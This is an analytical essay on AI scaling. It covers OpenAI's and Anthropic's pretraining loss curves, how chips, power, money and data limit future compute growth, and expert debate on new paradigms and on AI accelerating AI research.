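Such an error could explain GPT-4.5's odd result. If the new tokenizer split OpenAI's code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4 would have scored 0.96 on the new scale, and GPT-4.5's improvement would be 0.08 instead of 0.034. The implied floor would drop from 0.80 to about 0.69, near the floor implied by the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The 5% is an assumption, but a correction of that size would more than double the measured improvement from ten times more compute.

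### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's record is the best available check on the artefact explanation, because it comes from another company's models and test text. It runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than earlier ones and scores clearly higher on Anthropic's capability index than Fable 5.2, the company's best released model, according to 机器之心.

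Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat, which fits gw's account of a backlog at OpenAI. The apparent speedup at Anthropic also makes a pure artefact less likely, since a change in OpenAI's tokenizer could not have affected Anthropic's curve.

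Each company measures loss on its own code, so the loss levels are not comparable. oaoage reports that the slopes are comparable, but this comparison is rough. A company whose tokenizer makes longer tokens will show larger drops in loss per token for the same improvement, and one whose code has a higher loss floor will show smaller drops for the same growth in compute.

Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including models that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations, and that many took far fewer. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations in early 2023, so a Claude model under 10^26 used at most five times as much compute, more than three years later. If Anthropic's lower losses came from such models, better methods and data must account for much of the improvement. But McCandlish did not say which models were above 10^26, and his statement does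 not cover the three unreleased ones.

Jared Kaplan published the curve in response to Pachocki's proposal that companies adopt common limits on loss and other measures, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. It doesn't measure gains from RL. According to oaoage's summary, developers can also shift the number by changing how they train or how they format the test. And a limit would push them toward RL, which may be more dangerous. According to Lorica, Anthropic also points out that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train. Kaplan wants to track several measures together and plans to share data with OpenAI.

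The second drawback also matters for the forecast. If developers can change loss through formatting and the choice of training data, a company could report that the same capability step took more or less compute depending on how it set up the test.

### Why benchmark scores did not jump with loss

A fall in loss this large should also have shown up in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, loss fell by 0.08 and the ECI rose by 13 points. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.034 and the ECI rose by 11.4 points. At those rates, the drop of 0.12 between February and November 2026 should have added roughly 20 to 40 points, before any gains from RL. Reasoning models usually gain 14 points a year, which would add only about 10 points in that time.

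Techkoll describes a possible explanation, offered on December 5 by METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, for why neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. The researchers suggest that models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use many output tokens to reach an answer. Both indices let models write at length, so progress in the second ability can raise scores while loss stays the same. The balance between the two abilities has shifted over time in OpenAI's models. METR reviews such notes less than its research reports and says they don't necessarily represent its view.

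The first half of this account is well supported, because OpenAI's reasoning models improved quickly in 2024 and 2025 while their pretraining loss barely changed. The second half is harder to accept without more evidence. For the ECI to stay on trend in 2026, gains from using more tokens must have slowed just as pretraining sped up. That could have happened if OpenAI moved chips and researchers from RL to pretraining, or if RL had already reached the point where each further gain takes much more compute. But nobody has measured the second ability separately, and a fall in loss that was partly specific to code would produce the same pattern.

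Researchers could test METR's explanation by making successive OpenAI models answer with the same small number of tokens. If the explanation is right, scores under that restriction should have been nearly flat until early 2026, except for GPT-4.5, and should have risen steeply since. If scores rose no faster in 2026 than before, the drop in loss probably overstates the improvement in the underlying model.

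Anthropic's figures are less puzzling because, according to nostalgebraist, its ECI trend did not steepen until late 2025, shortly before its loss also seems to have started falling faster. OpenAI's ECI trend steepened in 2024, more than a year before its loss started falling faster.

### What data would decide the question

The most important missing number is each model's training compute. Raschka asked for OpenAI's chart with compute instead of date on the horizontal axis. If the 2026 fall in loss needed 16 times more effective compute, for example, OpenAI could have used 16 times more physical compute with the same methods, four times more with methods four times as efficient, or the same amount with methods 16 times as efficient. All three would give the same points on a chart of loss against date, but the first would support the forecast's claim about physical compute and the last would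 contradict it.

Compute figures alone would not show whether a new recipe saves a constant factor of compute or makes the loss curve steeper, because OpenAI usually changes its methods between models. Separating the two takes several models of different sizes trained with the same recipe. Developers routinely train such series to plan their large runs, so OpenAI probably already has the data. It could publish the fitted loss floor and exponent γ for the recipes behind GPT-4.5 and GPT-6.2, measured on the same text. If γ stayed at 0.155, cutting reducible loss by 30% would still take ten times more compute, however much better GPT-6.2 is. If γ rose to 0.20, the same cut would take about six times more.

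Some smaller disclosures would address the measurement problems. Reporting loss per byte would remove the effect of the tokenizer, and a second test set of ordinary prose would show whether the fall in loss is specific to code. Listing which models share a base would show how many separate pretraining runs the chart contains. The compute total should also include the compute used to generate synthetic training data.

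OpenAI's next models could provide a test fairly soon. At the rate that Cotra and Denain measured, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.69 in about five months. If the scaling law is unchanged and has an exponent of 0.155, that step would require eight times more effective compute with a floor of 0.5, or 41 times more with a floor of 0.6. If OpenAI reaches 0.69 and says how much compute the run took, outsiders could for the first time compare the physical compute needed for that step with the forecast.

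## How many more tenfold increases money, chips, power and data allow

Chips, electricity, text and money limit how many capability steps developers can take, whatever multiple of compute each step needs. Developers rarely disclose the compute used to train their latest models, but much is public about the data centers where they will train the next ones.

### Where past growth came from

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At that rate a tenfold increase takes 17 months. The evidence for the last two years is thin. The largest run Epoch AI knows of is still Grok 4's, at 5 × 10^26 operations. On trend, the largest run of December 2026 would use around 5 × 10^27, but nobody has documented one that big.

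Epoch AI fitted separate trends to the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the length of training runs. Among the ten largest models of their time, more chips account for 40% of the growth in training compute, measured in logarithms, longer runs for about a third and faster chips for roughly a quarter. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, those shares mean that the number of chips grows 1.8-fold, run length 1.65-fold and chip speed 1.5-fold. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers 500 systems, found similar rates for hardware, with the number of chips and the performance per chip each growing 1.6-fold a year, as ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* reports.

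### Why runs cannot keep getting longer

A developer aiming at a given release date can start early with today's chips and methods, or start later with better ones. Suppose chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate *g* per year, and the developer cannot change either once the run begins. A run of length *L* then achieves

effective compute ∝ L · e^(−gL)

which is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that methods become 3 times as efficient each year and that hardware price-performance improves 1.35-fold. That makes *g* equal to ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40, and the best length 0.71 years. This matches Epoch AI's own estimate of 8.6 months, which has an interval of 6.1 to 14.2. Runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, and on that trend they reach the limit in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

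The end to longer training runs is the most specific reason for the date in the forecast. Epoch AI says longer runs account for about a third of past growth in training compute, so without them fivefold growth would fall to 2.9-fold. Its 1.4-fold rate of growth in run length implies a smaller drop, to 3.6-fold. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips.

The limit on how long a training run should last also depends on how fast methods improve, which is itself in dispute in the forecast. If they improve 1.3-fold a year, the rate that Gundlach's experiments gave for 2019 to 2023, runs of up to 21 months are worthwhile. If they improve tenfold a year, runs should last less than five months. The limit is therefore loosest when methods improve slowly, which is also when physical compute matters most.

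Developers may also keep training runs well short of 8.6 months. Extending a run from three months to 8.6 takes 2.9 times as much compute but, by the formula above, yields only 1.5 times as much effective compute.

### The projection for 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run could reach about 2 × 10^29 operations by 2030 if someone were willing to pay for it. That is about 400 times Grok 4's compute, or 2.6 tenfold increases. Epoch also estimated a range for each possible bottleneck. The table measures chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power, and electricity in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is enough for roughly a million US homes.

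| Limit | Supply assumed for 2030 | Largest run (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Latency is the delay as data pass through a model's layers one after another. Larger models need more operations in sequence, and processing more text in parallel helps only up to a certain point. Latency won't be a significant limit for the next two tenfold increases in training compute.

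Epoch AI expected power to run short first. It estimated demand by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 27 MW. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute, but Epoch AI expected chips to become 4 times as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to halve the energy needed again, and runs to last 3 times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would draw about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 GW. Epoch AI expected US data centers to have about 30 GW for AI in 2030, of which the best-placed company could put 8 GW into one run.

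That supply estimate now looks low. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. Together, they would have over a third of the power projected for all AI in the United States four years later. As projected in 2024, the bottlenecks in chip production have been advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory rather than the processors themselves, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for 2025.

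The largest single site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Running for three months in 8-bit arithmetic at 40% of its top speed, it could perform about 9 × 10^27 operations. Epoch AI expects no meaningfully larger site until the second half of 2027, when it expects Meta's Hyperion to pass Colossus 2. Hyperion would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028 and could perform 2.3 × 10^28 operations in the same kind of run. The capacity of the largest site has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024. If it kept growing at that rate after Hyperion, the largest site could perform 2 × 10^29 operations in three months by late 2029, so the projection is still roughly on schedule.

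Developers could also link data centers at different sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10 GW network that would perform 5 × 10^28 operations in about 100 days, a hundred times the total used to train Grok 4. But all of these figures describe what companies could build, and the 2024 study did not settle whether they would pay for it.

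### Nesov's slowdown

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on LessWrong, argued in 2025 that money would slow the growth of compute before anything else did. His estimate follows the largest training systems:

| Year | System | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 24,000 A100 chips | – |
| 2024 | about 100,000 H100 chips | $4 to $5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips, in racks of 72 at about $4 million each | $22 to $28 billion |

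Raw computing speed rose about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55-fold a year, while the cost of a system rose 2.35-fold a year. If that trend continued, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov thought borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought nobody would fund unless AI had become far more valuable by then. Once budgets stop growing, compute grows only as fast as hardware gets cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year, so each tenfold increase takes 3.7 times as long. He expected compute to grow 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase to take until about 2050.

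Readers gave reasons to revise the estimate both up and down. If spending on chips levels off, suppliers may have to accept lower profit margins, and one reader who based the estimate on chip production instead of budgets got growth of 1.56-fold a year, a 2.8-fold slowdown. Another pointed out that chip sales pay for chip research, so flat spending could also slow hardware improvement.

The system Nesov forecast for 2026 now exists at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) puts the site at 1.02 million H100-equivalents and $31.2 billion, so Nesov was right about the computing power and somewhat low on the price. The site reached full size only in November 2026, so few if any of this year's models can have used all of it. According to OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the intelligence age*, GPT-5.5 was trained there. Epoch AI's timeline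 shows that the site had 130,000 H100-equivalents from late September 2025 and 250,000 from late December until after GPT-5.5's release. Three months of training on the whole site as it then stood would have allowed 0.8 to 1.6 × 10^27 operations.

That fits Nesov's newer estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 for the largest models of 2026, in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (Nesov, 2026). He assumes three-month runs at 40% of top speed and expects a company to use a quarter to a third of its power for pretraining from 2028 on.

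| Year of model | Power for pretraining | Largest run (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 GW | 1.3 × 10^27 |
| 2027 | 1 GW | 6 × 10^27 |
| 2028 | 3 GW | 2 × 10^28 |
| 2029 | 5 GW | 8 × 10^28 |
| 2030 | 7 GW | 10^29 |
| 2031 | 11 GW | 2.2 × 10^29 |

In this schedule, compute keeps growing about fourfold a year until 2029, then 1.7-fold a year. Growth still slows by about 2.7-fold, but at the late end of the range he first gave. The schedule also reaches a run of 2 × 10^29 about a year later than Epoch AI projects. The figures for later years depend on chips that Nvidia has not yet shipped, so they are guesses about hardware as well as budgets.

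Epoch AI expects a similar slowdown, but for a different reason, which is that the leading companies can't keep increasing their share of the world's computing power. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's has grown about threefold. If Anthropic and OpenAI hold 20% of the total now and keep growing a third faster than everyone else, they will hold about 80% within five years. After that they can grow only as fast as the industry. Large cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and chip performance per dollar rises 1.49-fold a year, which together would increase computing power about 2.5-fold a year.

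| What happens | Growth in training compute per year | Years for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| The trend since 2020 continues | 5× | 1.4 |
| Runs stop getting longer | 2.9× to 3.6× | 1.8 to 2.1 |
| Developers grow only as fast as the industry | 2.5× | 2.5 |
| Spending stops growing | 1.4× to 1.5× | 5.8 to 6.8 |

Construction time could slow compute growth further. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between planning a project and using it. Buying chips takes about half a year, building a very large data center or power plant takes two to three years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. Investors who want to see returns before paying for the next expansion must therefore wait longer each time. By this reasoning, a trillion-dollar cluster due around 2030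 slips to about 2035. But that article, from September 2025, assumed that a company's compute investment grew 2.2-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* has since reported that compute spending is growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, so longer lead times have not yet caused the expected slowdown.

### What two more tenfold steps would cost

Take Nesov's 1.3 × 10^27 as the starting point. On his assumptions, that run needs about 208,000 H100-equivalents for three months. Abilene cost about $30,600 per H100-equivalent, so a site of that size would cost $6.4 billion. Ten times the compute at the same prices costs ten times as much, but if hardware keeps getting 1.49 times cheaper each year and the next run comes *t* years later, the cost multiplies by only

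10 / 1.49^t

or about 4.5 if *t* is two years. That may be too optimistic, because companies tend to need their newest chips for serving customers. Nesov expects them to pretrain on the previous generation, which would take about 2 GW in 2028 and 8 GW in 2030. The last column of the table prices that power at $38 billion per gigawatt, Epoch AI's figure for a typical site.

| Run (operations) | H100-equivalents | Site at Abilene's prices | If hardware gets 1.49× cheaper a year | On the chips Nesov expects |
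|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10^27, in 2026 | 0.21 million | $6 billion | $6 billion | – |
| 1.3 × 10^28, in 2028 | 2.1 million | $64 billion | $29 billion | $76 billion |
| 1.3 × 10^29, in 2030 | 21 million | $640 billion | $130 billion | $300 billion |

A site lasts for years and does other work after the run. In Epoch AI's cost model, owning and running a site costs about 22% of its purchase price each year, so using the 2030 site for three months would cost $7 billion to $17 billion. The company's other computing would cost much more. If pretraining gets a quarter of the company's compute, the company would need data centers worth $0.5 to $1.2 trillion in total, which would cost roughly $115 to $270 billion a year. Renting would cost more, since the owner also takes a profit.

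The 2028 run is within reach of today's budgets. It implies yearly compute costs of about $20 to $60 billion, and Brockman has testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. The 2030 run would require OpenAI's spending to grow two- to fivefold over four years, which is slower than its recent pace of tripling every year.

Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly near $45 billion by May. Paying for the 2030 run would take three to six times the May figure, before salaries or any other cost. Large companies rarely grow that much in four years, but Anthropic has already grown faster.

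The companies that build the data centers have less room to increase spending. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts their capital spending for 2026 at nearly $700 billion, and Epoch AI found that this spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow or draw on savings to keep expanding. Epoch AI's case study of Anthropic nonetheless concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

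A third tenfold increase, to 1.3 × 10^30, would require data centers worth between $2 trillion and $5 trillion, even after another two years of falling prices. All AI capital spending worldwide is approaching $1 trillion a year, close to 1% of world output. Epoch AI thinks this spending could keep more than doubling from there only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically. Otherwise, developers can probably afford two more tenfold increases at close to the recent pace, but the third would take much longer.

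### Whether there is enough text

By Hoffmann's rule, ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as much text. The starting amount depends on the design of the model. Meta found that an ordinary model of Llama 3's size did best with about 40 tokens per parameter. In a mixture-of-experts model that uses an eighth of its parameters for each token, the best ratio is about three times higher, or 120 tokens per active parameter. Combining this ratio, *r*, with the rule that training takes six operations per parameter per token gives the number of tokens

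D = √(r · C / 6)

Nesov assumes that a developer has about 200 trillion different tokens, perhaps half of them text. He guesses that a developer whose data fall short by some factor does best to make the model larger by the square root of that factor and repeat the data that many times.

| Run (operations) | Ideal number of tokens | Multiple of 200 trillion | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
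| 1.3 × 10^27 | 160 trillion | 0.8 | 1 |
| 1.3 × 10^28 | 510 trillion | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 1.3 × 10^29 | 1,600 trillion | 8 | 2.8 |

The largest runs of 2026 may therefore be about the last that can use only fresh data. After that, repeating data makes up for much of the shortage. In published experiments, training on the same text up to about five times was nearly as good as using that much new text, and up to 15 times was still somewhat useful. Those experiments used less than a trillion tokens. A dataset hundreds of times larger already covers most topics many times, so repeating it might help less.

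Epoch AI was more optimistic about data in 2024. It counted about 500 trillion words on the indexed web, expected 50% more by 2030, and thought images, audio and video might triple the total. But its lower estimate of 400 trillion usable tokens is enough for a training run of about 5 × 10^28 FLOP only at Hoffmann's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. At 120 tokens per parameter, it is enough for 8 × 10^27 FLOP, which is less than ten times the 2026 level. According to Nesov, the sparser design gets three times as much out of each operation, which makes up part of this loss.

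A shortage of data makes a tenfold increase in compute less valuable but doesn't prevent it. Nesov estimates that a 2028 model will have 15 times the pretraining compute of a 2026 model, and will gain another factor of two from using a smaller share of its parameters at a time. Together these would give 30 times the effective compute if data were unlimited, but he guesses 20 times in practice. If he is right, the shortage reduces the gain by about a third, and it gets worse with each further step.

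Synthetic data could fill the gap, but generating it takes compute. Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter and training on it takes about six, so text from a model of the same size adds a third to the compute of the run. If the developer keeps only one attempt in ten, generating the text takes more than three times as much compute as training on what is kept. Such selection works best in mathematics and programming. It helps much less with knowledge of the world, because a model cannot check facts by writing more about them.

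## Expert judgement on whether a new paradigm is needed and when one might come

Developers can probably afford about two more tenfold increases in training compute at close to the recent pace. Scaling laws don't predict whether someone will find a better way to train models before developers reach that limit, so forecasters rely on researchers' judgement and on how often such discoveries came in the past. The researchers disagree partly because some are asking whether today's methods can ever produce a system that learns as people do, while others are asking how fast those methods will keep improving.

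### Sutskever's case for a return to research

Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of Safe Superintelligence (SSI) and former chief scientist of OpenAI, argued for new research in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and says companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk way to invest. He says another hundredfold increase in scale, or two tenfold steps, would make models different, but he doesn't believe it would transform everything.

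Sutskever's main reason is that models generalize far worse than people. He compares two students of competitive programming, one who practices for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, and another who practices for 100 hours and also does well. He and Patel agree that the second will have the better career. He thinks models resemble the first, because developers collect every problem they can find and then generate more. This could explain why the models of 2025 passed hard tests but, when asked to fix a bug, might introduce a second bug and then bring back the first.

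Sutskever takes people as proof that a better way of learning exists. He accepts that evolution gave people a head start in vision and movement. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, so he thinks people have a better learning method. He concedes that neurons may do more computation than researchers assume, which would make the method harder to copy. He says he has ideas about how to copy it but can't discuss them in public, so outsiders cannot judge them.

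He later clarified that current methods will keep producing improvements without stalling, but that something important will still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). This differs from the forecast, which concerns how much compute each capability step needs. Benchmark scores could keep rising with little extra compute while models still lacked that ability, or each step could take ten times more compute even if they lacked nothing. His date for the end of the age of scaling looks early, because OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling quickly again in 2026. Raschka takes this as support for the view that pretraining has not reached a plateau. But the loss was measured on OpenAI's own code, so it is weak evidence of whether models have begun to generalize like people.

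### LeCun, Marcus and Byrnes

Other skeptics want to replace more of the current design. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander sorts these skeptics by how much of it they would keep. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), thinks the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) may use deep learning but will not be a language model. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the field, expects it to combine deep learning with something else.

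Steven Byrnes, whose low estimate of progress in core training methods appeared earlier, expects a bigger break from current methods. He argues that the human cortex runs one fairly simple learning algorithm, that language models get most of their power by imitating human text, and that imitation has a ceiling. He thinks a system with the right algorithm might need only about one gaming graphics card, even for training. A reader who replied to him estimated that a person does very roughly 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime, about the same as GPT-3's training run and 1,700 times less than Grok 4's.

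If Byrnes is right, the compute needed for the next step along the current curve hardly matters, because many groups could already afford the paradigm that replaces it. Critics reply that discoveries worth this much money rarely go unnoticed for years, and that several rival designs match the Transformer without clearly beating it. One critic infers from this that most gains come from scale, but it could equally mean that all these designs share the same flaw. Byrnes can point to the human brain as an existence proof but has no working system, so his argument supports the possibility of a paradigm that needs much less compute but gives little evidence about whether one will emerge by 2027.

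### The view that current methods are enough

Pachocki and Alexander both expect a lot from the present approach, for different reasons. Pachocki credits pretraining with most of the intelligence in modern AI and expects further transformative abilities as loss falls. OpenAI is planning on that basis, and its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

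Alexander argues from history that new paradigms have been useful when an old one could no longer turn scale into results efficiently. Language models still can, so he expects that leading companies won't risk much on alternatives. If scaling failed, he thinks they would spend a few confused months trying proposals they already had, then continue from where they had stopped.

That picture fits a sudden halt in progress better than it fits this forecast. If each capability step takes ten times more compute, models keep improving at a rising cost, so a company may never reach the point where trying a different approach is clearly the safer choice.

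### What the candidates would do to the compute per step

Far better data efficiency is the candidate whose effect is easiest to calculate. If a new method lets a model learn as much from one token as current models learn from *q* tokens, *D* becomes *qD* in Hoffmann's formula. Because training compute is proportional to *N* × *D*, this is exactly equivalent to multiplying the compute budget by *q*. A tenfold gain in data efficiency would therefore replace one tenfold increase in compute, but the next step would still take ten times more compute.

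The multiple itself falls only if the advantage grows with the amount of data, which means a larger exponent β. With Hoffmann's other constants unchanged, the results are:

| Change in the method | Compute for a 30% cut in reducible loss |
|---|---|
| None | 10× |
| Each token teaches ten times as much | No increase for the first cut, then 10× |
| β doubles | 5.3× |
| The amount of data stops mattering | 2.9× |

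Even in the last row, each step takes almost three times more compute, because the model's size still limits performance. So a method that learned from as little text as a child does might still need larger runs, unless it also got more out of each parameter.

Another candidate is a better value function, which judges how well an attempt is going before it ends. In ordinary RL, the model is graded only at the end of an attempt, which may take thousands of steps. If it can tell after a thousand steps that an approach is hopeless, it can learn from that immediately, much as a chess player knows that losing a piece was bad without finishing the game. Sutskever expects value functions to make RL more efficient, but says developers could achieve the same results without them, only more slowly. By that description, value functions save compute but are not a new paradigm, although the saving could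 grow as tasks get longer.

Better generalization would also reduce the RL compute needed for a given broad improvement. Companies now have teams that build RL environments for one skill after another. If training on one skill carried over to the others, they would need fewer environments. No one has published a scaling law for this, so its effect on the compute multiple per capability step is unknown.

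With continual learning, a model's capability would keep rising after the training run, through compute that developers currently count as the cost of serving customers. Sutskever imagines a superintelligent 15-year-old who knows little but learns each job by doing it. Patel adds that copies of one model could work throughout the economy and combine what they learn. A capability step could then need far more compute in total without a larger final training run. Tests given at a model's release would miss much of the gain.

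The word "paradigm" can be ambiguous. RL, for example, first greatly reduced the compute needed for a given capability and later became a second thing to scale. Sutskever says that if someone finds a whole new way to train models, it becomes unclear whether to call it scaling or a better use of resources.

### Alexander's base rate

Alexander estimates when the next paradigm will arrive using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something should last about as long again as it already has. The Transformer appeared in 2017, nine years before he wrote, so by this rule the median wait for an equally large advance is nine more years. He puts the chance of one within three years at 25%.

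The 25% follows from assuming that the present is equally likely to be any point in the interval between two such advances. If the last one was *a* years ago, the chance that the next comes within *t* years is

P = t / (a + t)

With *a* at 9 and *t* at 3, the formula gives 3/12. It also gives the chance of an advance by the end of 2027, about a year from now, and shows how much the estimate depends on which past advance is used as the model for the next one.

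| Last comparable advance in Alexander's list | Years ago | Chance within one year | Years until the chance reaches 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought reasoning, 2024 | 2 | 33% | 0.7 |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback, 2022 | 4 | 20% | 1.3 |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 10% | 3 |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 6% | 5.3 |

The Transformer is the best comparison because it is the clearest case of a method that made the scaling curve steeper. On that basis, a new paradigm has about a one-in-ten chance of arriving by the end of 2027. If reasoning models count as a paradigm, the first row applies instead, but then a new paradigm need not change the compute multiple very much.

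Assuming a constant rate rather than Lindy's law makes little difference over so short a period. If advances arrived at random, once every nine years on average, the chance of one would be 11% within one year and 28% within three. The two assumptions differ mainly over the long run. The chance of going 27 years without a successor would be 5% under a constant rate and 25% under Lindy's law.

The assumption that the pace of discovery stays steady is more doubtful. The easiest ideas may be gone, but the field has many more researchers than it had in 2017. Alexander thinks these effects usually cancel out, but that growth in the field and help from AI will now speed up advances. Doubling the pace would raise the one-year chance of a Transformer-sized advance from 10% to 18%, and tripling it would raise the chance to 25%.

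His list also contains only advances that people later recognized as landmarks. A successor found in 2027 might not stand out at first, as the Transformer did not in small runs. A successor could also already be described in a paper no one has scaled up.

A new paradigm would also take time to go from discovery to use. ChatGPT came five years after the Transformer. Alexander argues that most of that time went into building up compute, which companies now have. That should shorten the delay, but companies would still have to test the method at several scales, adapt their data and software, and complete a training run lasting months. A method discovered in late 2027 would hardly affect the models released that year.

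Alexander's two arguments are also in tension. If companies neglect alternatives while language models are improving, a new paradigm is less likely when current methods do well. Its absence at the end of 2027 would then be partly a sign that nobody had needed one, which is the opposite of what the forecast's wording suggests.

### Whether AI is already speeding up research

The best evidence that the search might be getting faster is METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half METR staff spent eleven weeks studying internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. Scores on Anthropic's capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with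 a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump with the Mythos models rather than a lasting change in pace, but that the unreleased models make that reading hard to defend.

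*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, but thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic credited human research for the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% estimate. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

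If overall progress doubled in speed, researchers would be working much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster. With training compute growing no faster than before, efficiency gains would have to come 3 times as fast if they used to supply half of the growth, or 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two thirds. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3. She then assumes that researchers' labor and compute for experiments matter equally, so labor must increase by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Because the easier ideas run out, the increase needed is perhaps 10 times.

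Anthropic staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times, which is close. But the squaring comes from Cotra's simple model. Doubling progress would take an even larger increase in labor if experiments matter more than labor, and a smaller one if they matter less.

OpenAI has published more about activity than about results. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's agents do three days' work for every day its researchers work. In September, OpenAI cautioned that the overall pace of progress would probably not keep up with such measures. A November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates that agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of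 those that involved writing code to serve models.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed one above-trend model to more compute and investment. Yet in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind named AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. The situation may have changed within weeks, or he may have been describing a different kind of speed-up from the one in the October report.

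Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who follows this closely, also underestimated the pace. Mowshowitz recalls that Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. This is a reason to distrust confident predictions that AI's help will stay small, but one underestimate does not show that the acceleration will continue.

### Faster research without a new paradigm

Pachocki says 2027 may bring an avalanche of pretraining advances like the recent one in mathematics, which goes further than the evidence from Anthropic. Pretraining resembles mathematics in that a program can measure loss automatically and an AI system can try thousands of variations. But a training method that beats others in a small run may do worse in a large one, whereas the length of a proof doesn't affect whether it is correct. Checking how a method performs in large runs requires chips and takes months,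 even if new ideas come quickly.

Patel pressed Sutskever on this problem. Sutskever had argued that proving a new idea does not take the largest computers. He pointed out that AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom, ran on two graphics chips, and that no experiment in the Transformer paper used more than 64. Patel replied that the Transformer became the standard only after people had validated it at larger and larger scales. Both can be right, because a small group could discover the next paradigm with little compute and still be unable to tell it from 49 other promising ideas.

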